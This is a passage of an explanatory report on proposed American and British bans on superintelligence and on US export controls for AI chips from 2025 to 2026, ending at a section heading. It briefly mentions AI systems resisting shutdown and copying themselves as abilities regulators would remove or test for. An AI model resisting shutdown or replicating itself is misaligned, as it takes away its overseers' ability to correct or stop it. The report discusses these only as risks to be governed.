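Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and each advanced system would need approval before deployment. Officials would monitor systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown. According to Tom's Guide, they could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

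A company that broke the rules could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. Certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, so ordinary engineers at a large company seem to be at less risk than its executives. The sponsors compare these sentences with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

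### Existing models and users abroad

The House version's rule against fine-tuning covered models would make those already in use harder to maintain, because companies use fine-tuning to correct harmful behaviour as well as to add abilities. If someone found a new way to bypass a model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, its maker might have to rely on filters outside the model or withdraw it. The maker could probably still connect the model to a search engine to give it recent information without changing its weights, though whether that counts as modifying the system would depend on how officials read the law. An exception for safety repairs would remove much of the maintenance problem.

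Foreign users mostly reach American models through the same companies and servers as Americans do. The June 2026 order separated users by citizenship, but the pause makes no distinction by nationality, so a nurse in Nairobi and a nurse in Ohio would keep the same existing model and wait for the same new ones. However, American officials would also be deciding for the nurse in Nairobi, who has no vote in American elections, and she too would lose a model if they ordered a company to shut it down.

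An American law wouldn't stop a Chinese company from releasing a better model during the pause, and people in Kenya could use it. An American company that offered the same model to its customers might be breaking the law, since the House version forbids deploying an unreleased covered system. The pause could therefore temporarily leave Americans with weaker models than people elsewhere. It would also give Chinese companies a chance to win foreign customers who had relied on American companies.

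### A national ban with export controls

Sanders and Casar's bill would make it official American policy to seek treaties and work with allies so that no country builds superintelligence, with export controls as one of the tools, according to the release that Orlando Advocate reprinted. Such a clause gives officials a goal but normally no deadline, and it can't oblige other governments to agree. The Commerce Department can already restrict chip exports under a 2018 law.

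The clause would change the purpose of the controls. Selling chips to Japan or Britain does no harm if the aim is to keep China's military behind. But if the aim is to prevent superintelligence everywhere, a British company trying to build one is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and the United States would have a reason to restrict both. An American government would probably approach an ally privately first, and would be more likely to cut off a rival's chips without much discussion.

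The sponsors don't explain in their summaries what a country must do to keep its access to chips. MIRI's draft treaty would by default approve chip sales to any state that joined and accepted inspections. Under the American bill, a country could pass an identical ban and still have no assurance that the United States would sell it chips. Its hospitals and universities might then go without chips because American officials distrusted its government. A rule that countries with an equivalent, verified ban keep their access would make the controls fairer and give governments a reason to adopt such a ban.

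Still, the bill has an advantage over ordinary chip controls because the United States would also be subject to the ban. Other governments couldn't easily accuse it of reserving superintelligence for its own companies, though they could complain, with some justification, that those companies would keep selling the strong models they had already released.

In an interview quoted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compared the agreements he wants to those of the Cold War. The export controls also have a Cold War precedent. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, and for part of that time Washington was also negotiating arms treaties with Moscow. Some restricted technology still got through, as in the 1980s, when a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly supplied the Soviet Union with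 equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The controls slowed the Soviet Union despite such leaks, but one large leak could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

If the bill had no effect abroad, it might delay superintelligence only briefly. MIRI's drafters estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. Tighter chip controls could lengthen that period, though China has large stocks of chips and makes its own. The bill therefore depends on its international clause, which is the part Congress has the least power to carry out.

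### The British bill

Sobel's bill would require the British government to seek an international ban on superintelligence. This is a modest legal obligation, because ministers could meet it by proposing a treaty even if no other country agreed, and British courts are reluctant to supervise how a government conducts negotiations.

The duty would nevertheless suit Britain's position. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the largest AI companies and the main chipmakers are elsewhere, so a ban in Britain alone would stop little of the world's frontier training. Britain has also had some success as a host, persuading the United States, China and more than 20 other countries to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. Other governments might accept a British proposal more readily than one from a country that leads in AI, though any ban would still need American and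 Chinese agreement.

The bill has little chance of becoming law without ministers' support. It is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual member, not the government, introduced it. The government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, and most such bills never reach a final vote. Members often use them to put an idea on record and find out who supports it. Sobel may find allies among the more than 100 British parliamentarians who, by the end of 2025, had backed a campaign by ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

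### Can a law define superintelligence?

Some critics doubt that legislators can define superintelligence precisely enough to ban it. American proposals have already used several definitions. One is in *S. 2938* (2025), the U.S. Senate testing bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. According to the bill-summary website CongressDocket, that definition combines superhuman cognitive performance with an ability to operate autonomously for long periods.

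| Text | Comparison with people | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Superhuman performance | Must also operate autonomously for long periods |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains | Or could disempower humanity |
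| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds people across most domains | Or could destroy or disempower humanity |

None of these phrases specifies which humans the system must be compared with. A current model knows more law than the average person and more medicine than the average lawyer, but a specialist may still do better in either field. A company's lawyers would compare the system with the best specialists, while a prosecutor might compare it with an ordinary adult. They could also disagree about how to count domains. If writing poetry, contracts and advertisements counts as three domains rather than one, a good language model will exceed people in more domains.

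Testing wouldn't fully solve this. A model's results depend on the tools it has and the time it gets to think, so a model that fails a task in the laboratory may succeed when a customer connects it to better software. The second test in the Sanders–Casar bill is even harder to apply, because nobody can run an experiment to see whether a system could destroy humanity. Officials would have to infer this from narrower abilities, such as whether the system can break into computers or copy itself to other machines.

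Timing is also a problem, because a ban on development has to apply before anyone can test the system. MIRI's draft avoids this problem with a permanent compute cap. The American bill uses a numerical threshold only during the pause. After that, the permanent ban would depend on the bill's wording, the department's rules and its officials' judgement.

That creates a constitutional problem in the United States, where a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it left judges to guess which crimes presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. A defendant facing 20 years in prison for building something that exceeded people "across most domains" would surely raise the same objection.

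Legislators do ban things they can't define exactly. American law treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose. This covers poisons nobody has invented yet, but also many household products. Federal prosecutors used the law against a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover, but the Supreme Court ruled in Bond v. United States (2014) that it didn't apply. The law survived because judges could tell a domestic quarrel from chemical warfare. They would find it much harder to decide whether a new AI model was slightly better than people at most things or slightly worse.

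A ban is still possible despite these difficulties. The recklessness requirement would protect a developer who had good reason to think a system was legal. The department could publish a list of tests and treat any system that passed a set number of them as forbidden, or require a company to stop and ask for a ruling once a model came close. A numerical limit could supplement the verbal definition if officials kept it up to date. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which uses 10^26 operations to define advanced AI, lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition for Congress to approve. With provisions like these, the word "superintelligence" would matter less to a court than the department's rules, and the disagreement would shift to who writes them.

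### Stopping, slowing down or carrying on

Sanders's supporters include people who build AI systems. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed the bill, saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", the Los Angeles Times reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Such endorsements show that some people who know the technology fear superintelligence, but not how common that fear is inside the companies.

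Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, in an essay for Francis Fukuyama's magazine calling for a ban, argues that slowing down is not enough. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building one in 2032 instead of 2029 only postpones the disaster. A slower schedule helps if researchers use the extra years to solve the problem and companies stop if it remains unsolved. Miotti would start with a prohibition so that a company couldn't decide for itself that it had waited long enough.

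Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

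A company can take the first step alone, and outsiders with daily access would probably notice dangers that a short test before release would miss, but someone has to act on their warnings. The second step is legally harder, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and companies might need the government's permission to make one. Sanders's office is sceptical of any voluntary promise. According to MeriTalk, it pointed out that AI companies had said they would halt if their systems became unsafe, and claimed that none had taken "meaningful steps" to honour this. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, though the bill would require a much longer one.

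Amodei's approach also relies more on restricting access. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that keeping advanced chips from authoritarian states would give democracies a lead, which they could use to develop AI more carefully. With a lead of a year, American companies could take several extra months over safety without falling behind. They would have little extra time if Chinese companies were only a few months behind. The policy also makes global cooperation harder to arrange, since China would be agreeing to a slower pace set by countries that deny it chips. A ban accepted by both the United States and China wouldn't need the lead, but Amodei's plan could start before China agreed to anything.

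Other opponents of the bill think the larger danger is losing the benefits of better AI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said in a statement from ITIF (2026) that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. This objection applies most clearly to the pause, which would delay new general-purpose models whether or not they were close to superintelligence. Its strength against the permanent ban depends on how much of the benefit requires a system that exceeds people at most things. Narrower or weaker models might provide many of the medical advances, but nobody knows how many.

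President Trump rejects both a ban and a slower pace. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. He also said in the speech that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams concluded that he didn't know the term had a specific meaning. The bill defines the term itself, so the new usage wouldn't change it, but it could easily confuse voters about what Sanders wants to ban. Trump's administration treats advanced AI largely as a contest with China, although it has also opened talks with Beijing about the risks.

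### After the November elections

Neither chamber has passed the American bill. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions were still in committee after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, responded to the result by calling for a pause on advanced AI, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

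A Democratic majority would help with the first obstacle, because the majority party chairs the committees and decides which bills get a hearing. Sanders and Casar had said that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won. They would have to reintroduce it, since unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, and they could then revise the definition and the rules on maintaining existing models.

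The later obstacles are much larger. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and a president who wants to encourage superintelligence would presumably veto a ban on it. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. Democrats themselves may prefer something milder than a ban. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders introduced his bill.

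The elections also included roughly 45 local ballot measures about data centres, and voters approved about 33 that restricted them. Landes warns against counting these as votes against superintelligence, because the campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. The votes could still slow data centre construction in some places, but a company that loses a site in one county can look elsewhere.

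## United States limits on AI chips by country, 2025 to 2026

MIRI's draft treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill would use export controls to support a ban, but since October 2022 the United States government has used them to hold back China's AI without restricting what American companies build. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the controls, stopped sales of the most advanced chips to China and to Chinese companies abroad in 2022 and 2023, but those companies found ways to buy or rent the chips through other countries. In January 2025 the government tried to prevent this by capping the number of chips that most countries could buy, but it never enforced the caps. It tried again in November 2026, when it adopted a rule that depends mainly on who uses the chips.

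### Allies, embargoed countries and everyone else

A week before it left office, the Biden administration announced BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. In it, officials argued that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but could also improve healthcare and education if trustworthy companies ran them securely. So they tried to let AI spread while keeping the largest clusters of chips, and the training of the strongest models, in a few countries.

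| Group | Countries | Advanced chips | Closed weights of the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | The United States and 18 others | Almost no limits | Almost no limits |
| Middle group | Most of the world | Capped | Licence normally refused, but allied companies could store their own there securely |
| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

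The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, according to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Gibson Dunn. The embargoed group came from an existing list of arms embargoes, so it included countries unlikely to train a frontier model, such as Haiti, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

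The limits on a company depended on where its ultimate parent was headquartered as well as where the chips would go. A Chinese company's data centre in Germany therefore did not benefit from Germany's status.

### What a middle-group country could buy

The caps would not have affected most universities and hospitals. Any customer in the middle group could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these purchases would not have counted towards the country's limit. The "overwhelming majority" of orders were this small, according to the White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 would not have counted either, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) noted. A country could have bought any number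 of these chips to run models that others had trained.

Larger orders counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. A government could double its allocation by signing an agreement to align its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policies with those of the United States.

A company from the middle group could also apply for its own allowance in each country where it wanted to build. It had to meet strict security standards and get approval from four federal departments. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), its chips would then no longer count against the country's allocation. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set these company limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

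The table converts each allowance into training time, assuming that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and that all the chips are used for a single run. The last column is based on a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025.

| Allowance | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's small orders in a year | 1,700 | 4.7 years | 23 years |
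| A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 49,901 | 58 days | 290 days |
| A whole country with a government agreement | 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days |
| An approved company by the end of 2025 | 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days |
| An approved company by the end of 2026 | 270,000 | 11 days | 54 days |
| An approved company by the end of 2027 | 320,000 | 9 days | 45 days |

Take Poland as an example. If one Polish cloud company without special approval had used up the national allocation in 2025, it could have bought:

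790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

At the price CSIS assumed, they would have cost about $1.25 billion. No other Polish company could then have made a large purchase under the national allocation until 2028, and BIS hadn't said what the allocation would be after that. Small orders would still have been possible. Ten universities each buying 1,699 H100s a year for three years would have ended up with 50,970, more than the national allocation.

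With special approval, the same company could have owned 320,000 H100s in Poland by the end of 2027, for about $8 billion. These chips could have matched the largest training run of 2025 in a month and a half. So the caps left it physically possible for a rich country in the middle group to train a very capable model. They were meant to keep such a country about a year behind, and it could get that close only if American officials had approved the company.

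CSIS argued that the caps would shrink as chips improved, because the national allocation would cover only about 22,000 of the newer B200s. That is a little misleading, since 22,000 B200s can do as much work as 50,000 H100s. But the allocation would have shrunk relative to what American companies were buying, which is what matters to a country that hopes to compete.

Companies from allied countries could also build in the middle group of countries, but could put no more than 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one of them and no more than 25% outside the allied countries altogether. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such a requirement in American export law.

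### The licence for model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the strongest open-weight model. Officials presumably saw little point in restricting a closed model when anyone could download a better one.

BIS claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on chips it controlled, which meant nearly all advanced ones. A Polish company that trained such a model in Warsaw would have needed American permission to send a copy to India, and officials would normally have refused. CSIS adds that even a transfer within a country could need a licence. Gibson Dunn called the scope of BIS's claim "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it, since a foreign developer might not know about it.

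A developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights, but this might have been hard for a developer with few chips. It would have had to rent computing power for training and persuade the owner that it would publish the weights. CSIS thought owners might refuse, because nobody can verify such a promise before training starts.

### The defence and the complaints

The White House defended the rule as a way for American companies to expand abroad quickly while "keeping frontier training at home". Companies tend to build data centres where electricity is cheap and governments are generous, so without some limit the largest clusters might have ended up in countries that couldn't protect them. A foreign government could seize a data centre on its territory, or Chinese spies could steal model weights. These dangers were real, but the security standards in the same rule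 addressed some of them without limiting how many chips a country could have.

The rule also loosened some restrictions. Previously, any sale of advanced chips to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had required a licence. CSIS expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome the clearer terms. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) that the rule made it simpler for a few large American cloud companies, including Microsoft, to expand abroad.

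Many governments objected to being placed in the middle group, which included Greece, Portugal, Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members. The US government seems to have judged countries partly by how well they enforced export controls. That is a reasonable test for a rule against smuggling, but it is hard to explain to an ally. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) criticised the result as a two-tiered world order in which a few countries would dominate the rest.

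Supporters could reply that few middle-group countries were going to train frontier models anyway. CSIS thought this missed the point, because forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it will probably lose.

Some countries also had a lot of money at stake. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, because its data-centre capacity was set to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. The American software company Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have put the company over the 7% limit. Owners of half-built data centres had loans to repay and no assurance of getting chips, so they would probably have leased their buildings to American companies. Australia, an ally with cheap energy and plenty of planned capacity, was likely to gain much of the lost business.

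Nvidia called the rule misguided on the day it came out and said it would weaken American competitiveness. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new Trump administration to remove the caps on the middle group, warning that customers in those countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Both companies wanted to sell more abroad, but Microsoft objected even though SemiAnalysis counted it among the companies likely to benefit from the rule.

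China couldn't soon have made enough chips to replace American ones. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis projected that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million chips, most of them faster, in the United States alone. Chinese companies would have wanted most of the Huawei chips. The warning about Chinese suppliers was stronger over ten years than over two. It was also stronger for models than for chips, because anyone could already download a Chinese open-weight model without permission from either government.

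### Shelved before it took effect

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. A week earlier, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule and replace it with a simpler one. On 13 May BIS announced the repeal and told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). CSIS had thought Trump was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule.

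BIS said it was rescinding the rule because it would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Trump also preferred to bargain with governments one at a time. He was visiting the Gulf that week, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which would have been hard to build under a national allocation of 50,000 H100s.

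The promised replacement for the old rule took 18 months. For much of that time, lawyers couldn't say which parts of the old rule were still valid. Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* describes the uncertainty the delay caused.

### Rented, smuggled and licensed chips

Chinese companies could get computing power abroad throughout this period, and renting it seemed to be legal. In October 2023 BIS had banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it hadn't clearly said whether the ban covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, which National Law Review (2026) attributes largely to data centres serving China. CSIS forecast that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia, enough to run about 450,000 H100s at roughly 1.4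 kilowatts each, including cooling.

Smuggling is much harder to measure, and little is known about its scale. MIRI's estimate ranges from 100,000 to a million H100s. Trade figures don't show how many chips are smuggled. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1% of its chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. This is a normal way to organise trade, but the extra paperwork also makes smuggling easier to hide.

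The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. Singapore's police and customs began investigating it in February 2025 over possible false declarations when buying servers, and American officials took part in an on-site check that June. Malaysia is investigating its local subsidiary. UA.News' *Malaysia urges data centers to comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Megaspeed denies evading American controls. The United States has blacklisted several other companies in the region.

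Since January 2026 Chinese companies have also been able to apply openly for some chips. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips. These include Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, and a comparable chip from AMD.

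Total shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half the number that customers have bought for use in the United States. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worked out what this allows in CNAS (2026), assuming that Americans had bought 85% of the two million H200s sold:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s

China may therefore buy up to 17 times as many H100-equivalents as the 2025 rule allocated to Poland, although that rule would have refused China nearly everything. This comparison slightly overstates China's access, because every Chinese order needs a licence and the conditions are strict. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*, they include independent testing, extensive disclosure and a ban on passing model weights to undisclosed users, and will probably limit the number of approvals. The Institute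 for Progress, another Washington think tank, says officials must also refuse any order that would take chips away from American customers.

China's government has been cautious about these sales as well. The Institute for Progress found that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for import approvals from Beijing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in mid-March that the company had secured approvals and would resume production. Beijing presumably wants its companies to have good chips but also to keep buying Huawei's. Even 250,000 H200s would be a large addition, since together they could perform 10^26 operations in under two weeks, but that figure counts chips produced rather than chips that reached China.

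### The test for data centres with Chinese customers

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around its ban on sales by renting the same chips in another country, according to its press release (BIS, 2026). It issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the public can still comment, here until 19 January 2027.

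Anyone who exports advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP. These customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review translates the threshold into 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's large GB200 racks. The amount of training this allows follows from the same assumptions as before:

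758 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 380 days

A Chinese company renting just under the limit would therefore need a little over a year to train a model at the level where the Sanders–Casar pause begins, and about 52 years to match the largest training run of 2025. About 50 such sites working together could finish the larger run in a year, but BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so they would be far over the limit.

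The threshold is strict by earlier standards. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a single middle-group customer buy each year without a licence. It is equivalent to roughly one megawatt of H100s, whereas in May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

Exporters have to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether companies from embargoed countries indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use.

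The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre in Indonesia bought its chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission. This requirement can apply to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

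The rule exempts data centres used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video in a social media feed. ByteDance could presumably use this exemption for TikTok's recommendations but not for training a chatbot. Compliance may be hard to check, since the same chips can do both jobs.

This test also applies to American companies when they run data centres abroad. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have never left the country. So a Chinese company could apparently still rent 10,000 H100s in Texas, though American officials can inspect a site there much more easily than one in Malaysia.

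Lawyers also doubt that BIS has the authority to restrict remote access to AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell cloud companies that selling computing capacity wasn't an export. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. BIS now says its 2023 rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it asks companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. A company that followed the earlier advice in good faith would have a strong complaint, and a court might agree.

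### Licences for five countries, and the Emirates

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS chose these five countries because it thought too many chips sent there were at risk of being passed on to China. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

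A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States doesn't need this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company each wanted 20,000 chips for neighbouring data centres near Kuala Lumpur, only the Malaysian company would have to wait for a licence. BIS may have good reason to trust a company it can easily take to court, but the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage over local ones.

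The United Arab Emirates isn't one of the five because chip exports there already needed licences. BIS extended its chip controls to much of the Middle East in 2023, and the new rule restores those requirements, which the Diffusion Rule would have changed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Emirates' terms depend in practice on deals with Washington and on licences for particular companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At CSIS's conversion rate that is about 133,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to the whole country. The test for Chinese customers also applies to data centres in the Emirates.

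BIS also used the November rule to formally repeal most of the Diffusion Rule, including the licence requirement for model weights. No general American rule now limits access to the weights of closed models by country, although in June the government restricted access to two particular models by order.

### Rationing countries or screening customers

The two rules treat the same data centres very differently:

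| Case | Diffusion Rule, 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company with Polish customers | National or company cap | No cap |
| Malaysian company with Malaysian customers | National or company cap | Licence |
| American company in Malaysia | At most 7% of its computing power | No country licence, but monthly reports |
| Foreign data centre renting to a Chinese company | Loses its favourable terms | Licence above 12 million TPP |
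| Exporting closed weights above 10^26 operations | Licence | No specific licence |

A national cap works even when customers lie. If Malaysia could import only 50,000 H100s, smugglers and renters could get no more than that through Malaysia. But national caps would also have limited Swiss banks and Polish hospitals that had never done business with a Chinese AI company, and their governments could do little except sign an agreement with Washington.

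Screening leaves these customers alone and concentrates on the companies that worry the United States, but it works only if someone knows who those companies are. Many data centres provide the building and the power while a tenant owns the servers and rents them out. The owner of the building may never learn who the final user is, and an AI company can set up a subsidiary in a third country to rent the servers. The 2026 rule traces ownership to the ultimate parent company, which helps against a simple shell company but much less against a well-paid local partner with no formal connection to China.

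The licence requirements for the five countries suggest that BIS doesn't fully trust its own screening. They bring back restrictions by country, and for small buyers they may be stricter than the Diffusion Rule was. A Malaysian university that wanted 200 H100s wouldn't have needed a licence under that rule, but now it probably would.

The aims have changed too. The Diffusion Rule was meant to keep frontier training in allied countries, so it restricted India and Switzerland as well as China. Under the November rule, a Swiss company can buy as many chips as it can afford and train a model of any size. This makes sense if China is the only danger. The new rule does less than the old one to reduce any risk from superintelligence itself, though neither limited what companies could build in the United States.

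Both rules depend on where a company has its headquarters, not on the nationality of its staff, so a Chinese engineer at a Singapore start-up may use its chips as her colleagues do. The embargoed group still includes many poor countries, such as Haiti and Somalia, but few companies from those two would have rented 758 H100s anyway.

### How the newly licensed countries responded

Lawrence Wong said his government didn't enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that used Singapore to get around them. The government tracks the chips that local data centres use and is willing to arrange checks by American officials. Wong thought Singapore could manage losing some re-export trade and was more concerned about getting chips for its own companies. On 17 November the two governments agreed to work out arrangements for "trusted access".

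Malaysia has more to lose. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027. That case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of ongoing construction. The loss would be noticeable but small for an economy growing at about 5% a year.

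Malaysian ministers promised to comply with the rule and asked Washington what exactly it required. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that once he had the requirements, he would pass them on to all 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). He said the authorities had no evidence so far of tenants illegally re-exporting chips.

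That may be partly because nobody had collected the information. Johari's ministry didn't yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never had to report them, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the controlled chips they import, but the government doesn't expect to bring its data-centre bill to parliament until 2027. The American deadline for existing customers is in February. Until then, an operator with no Chinese users could lose its chip supply because it can't prove it has none.

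Brazil and Indonesia also have large plans at risk. The Brazilian company Scala wants to build a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" costing more than $90 billion, which CSIS thought could become the world's largest AI data centre. Scala will now need American licences for its chips unless its customers are American companies that buy their own. In Indonesia, the Chinese company Tencent has promised $500 million to develop its third data centre in the country by 2030. It faces both the licence requirement for Indonesia and the test for Chinese customers.

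Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has since taken a firmer position than his ministers. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. This is almost the reverse of the American rule, which exempts American companies from the new country licence and requires it for all others. Anwar can welcome Chinese and European investors, but Nvidia still can't sell to them without a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or blacklist companies there.

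## The June 2026 order that barred foreigners from two AI models

The chip rules of 2025 and 2026 restricted who could buy or rent computing power, but people in most countries could still use American models over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two of those models for every foreign national. The order lasted 18 days. It was the first known use of US export controls to restrict a particular frontier model, according to an analysis in National Law Review (2026).

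### From release to shutdown

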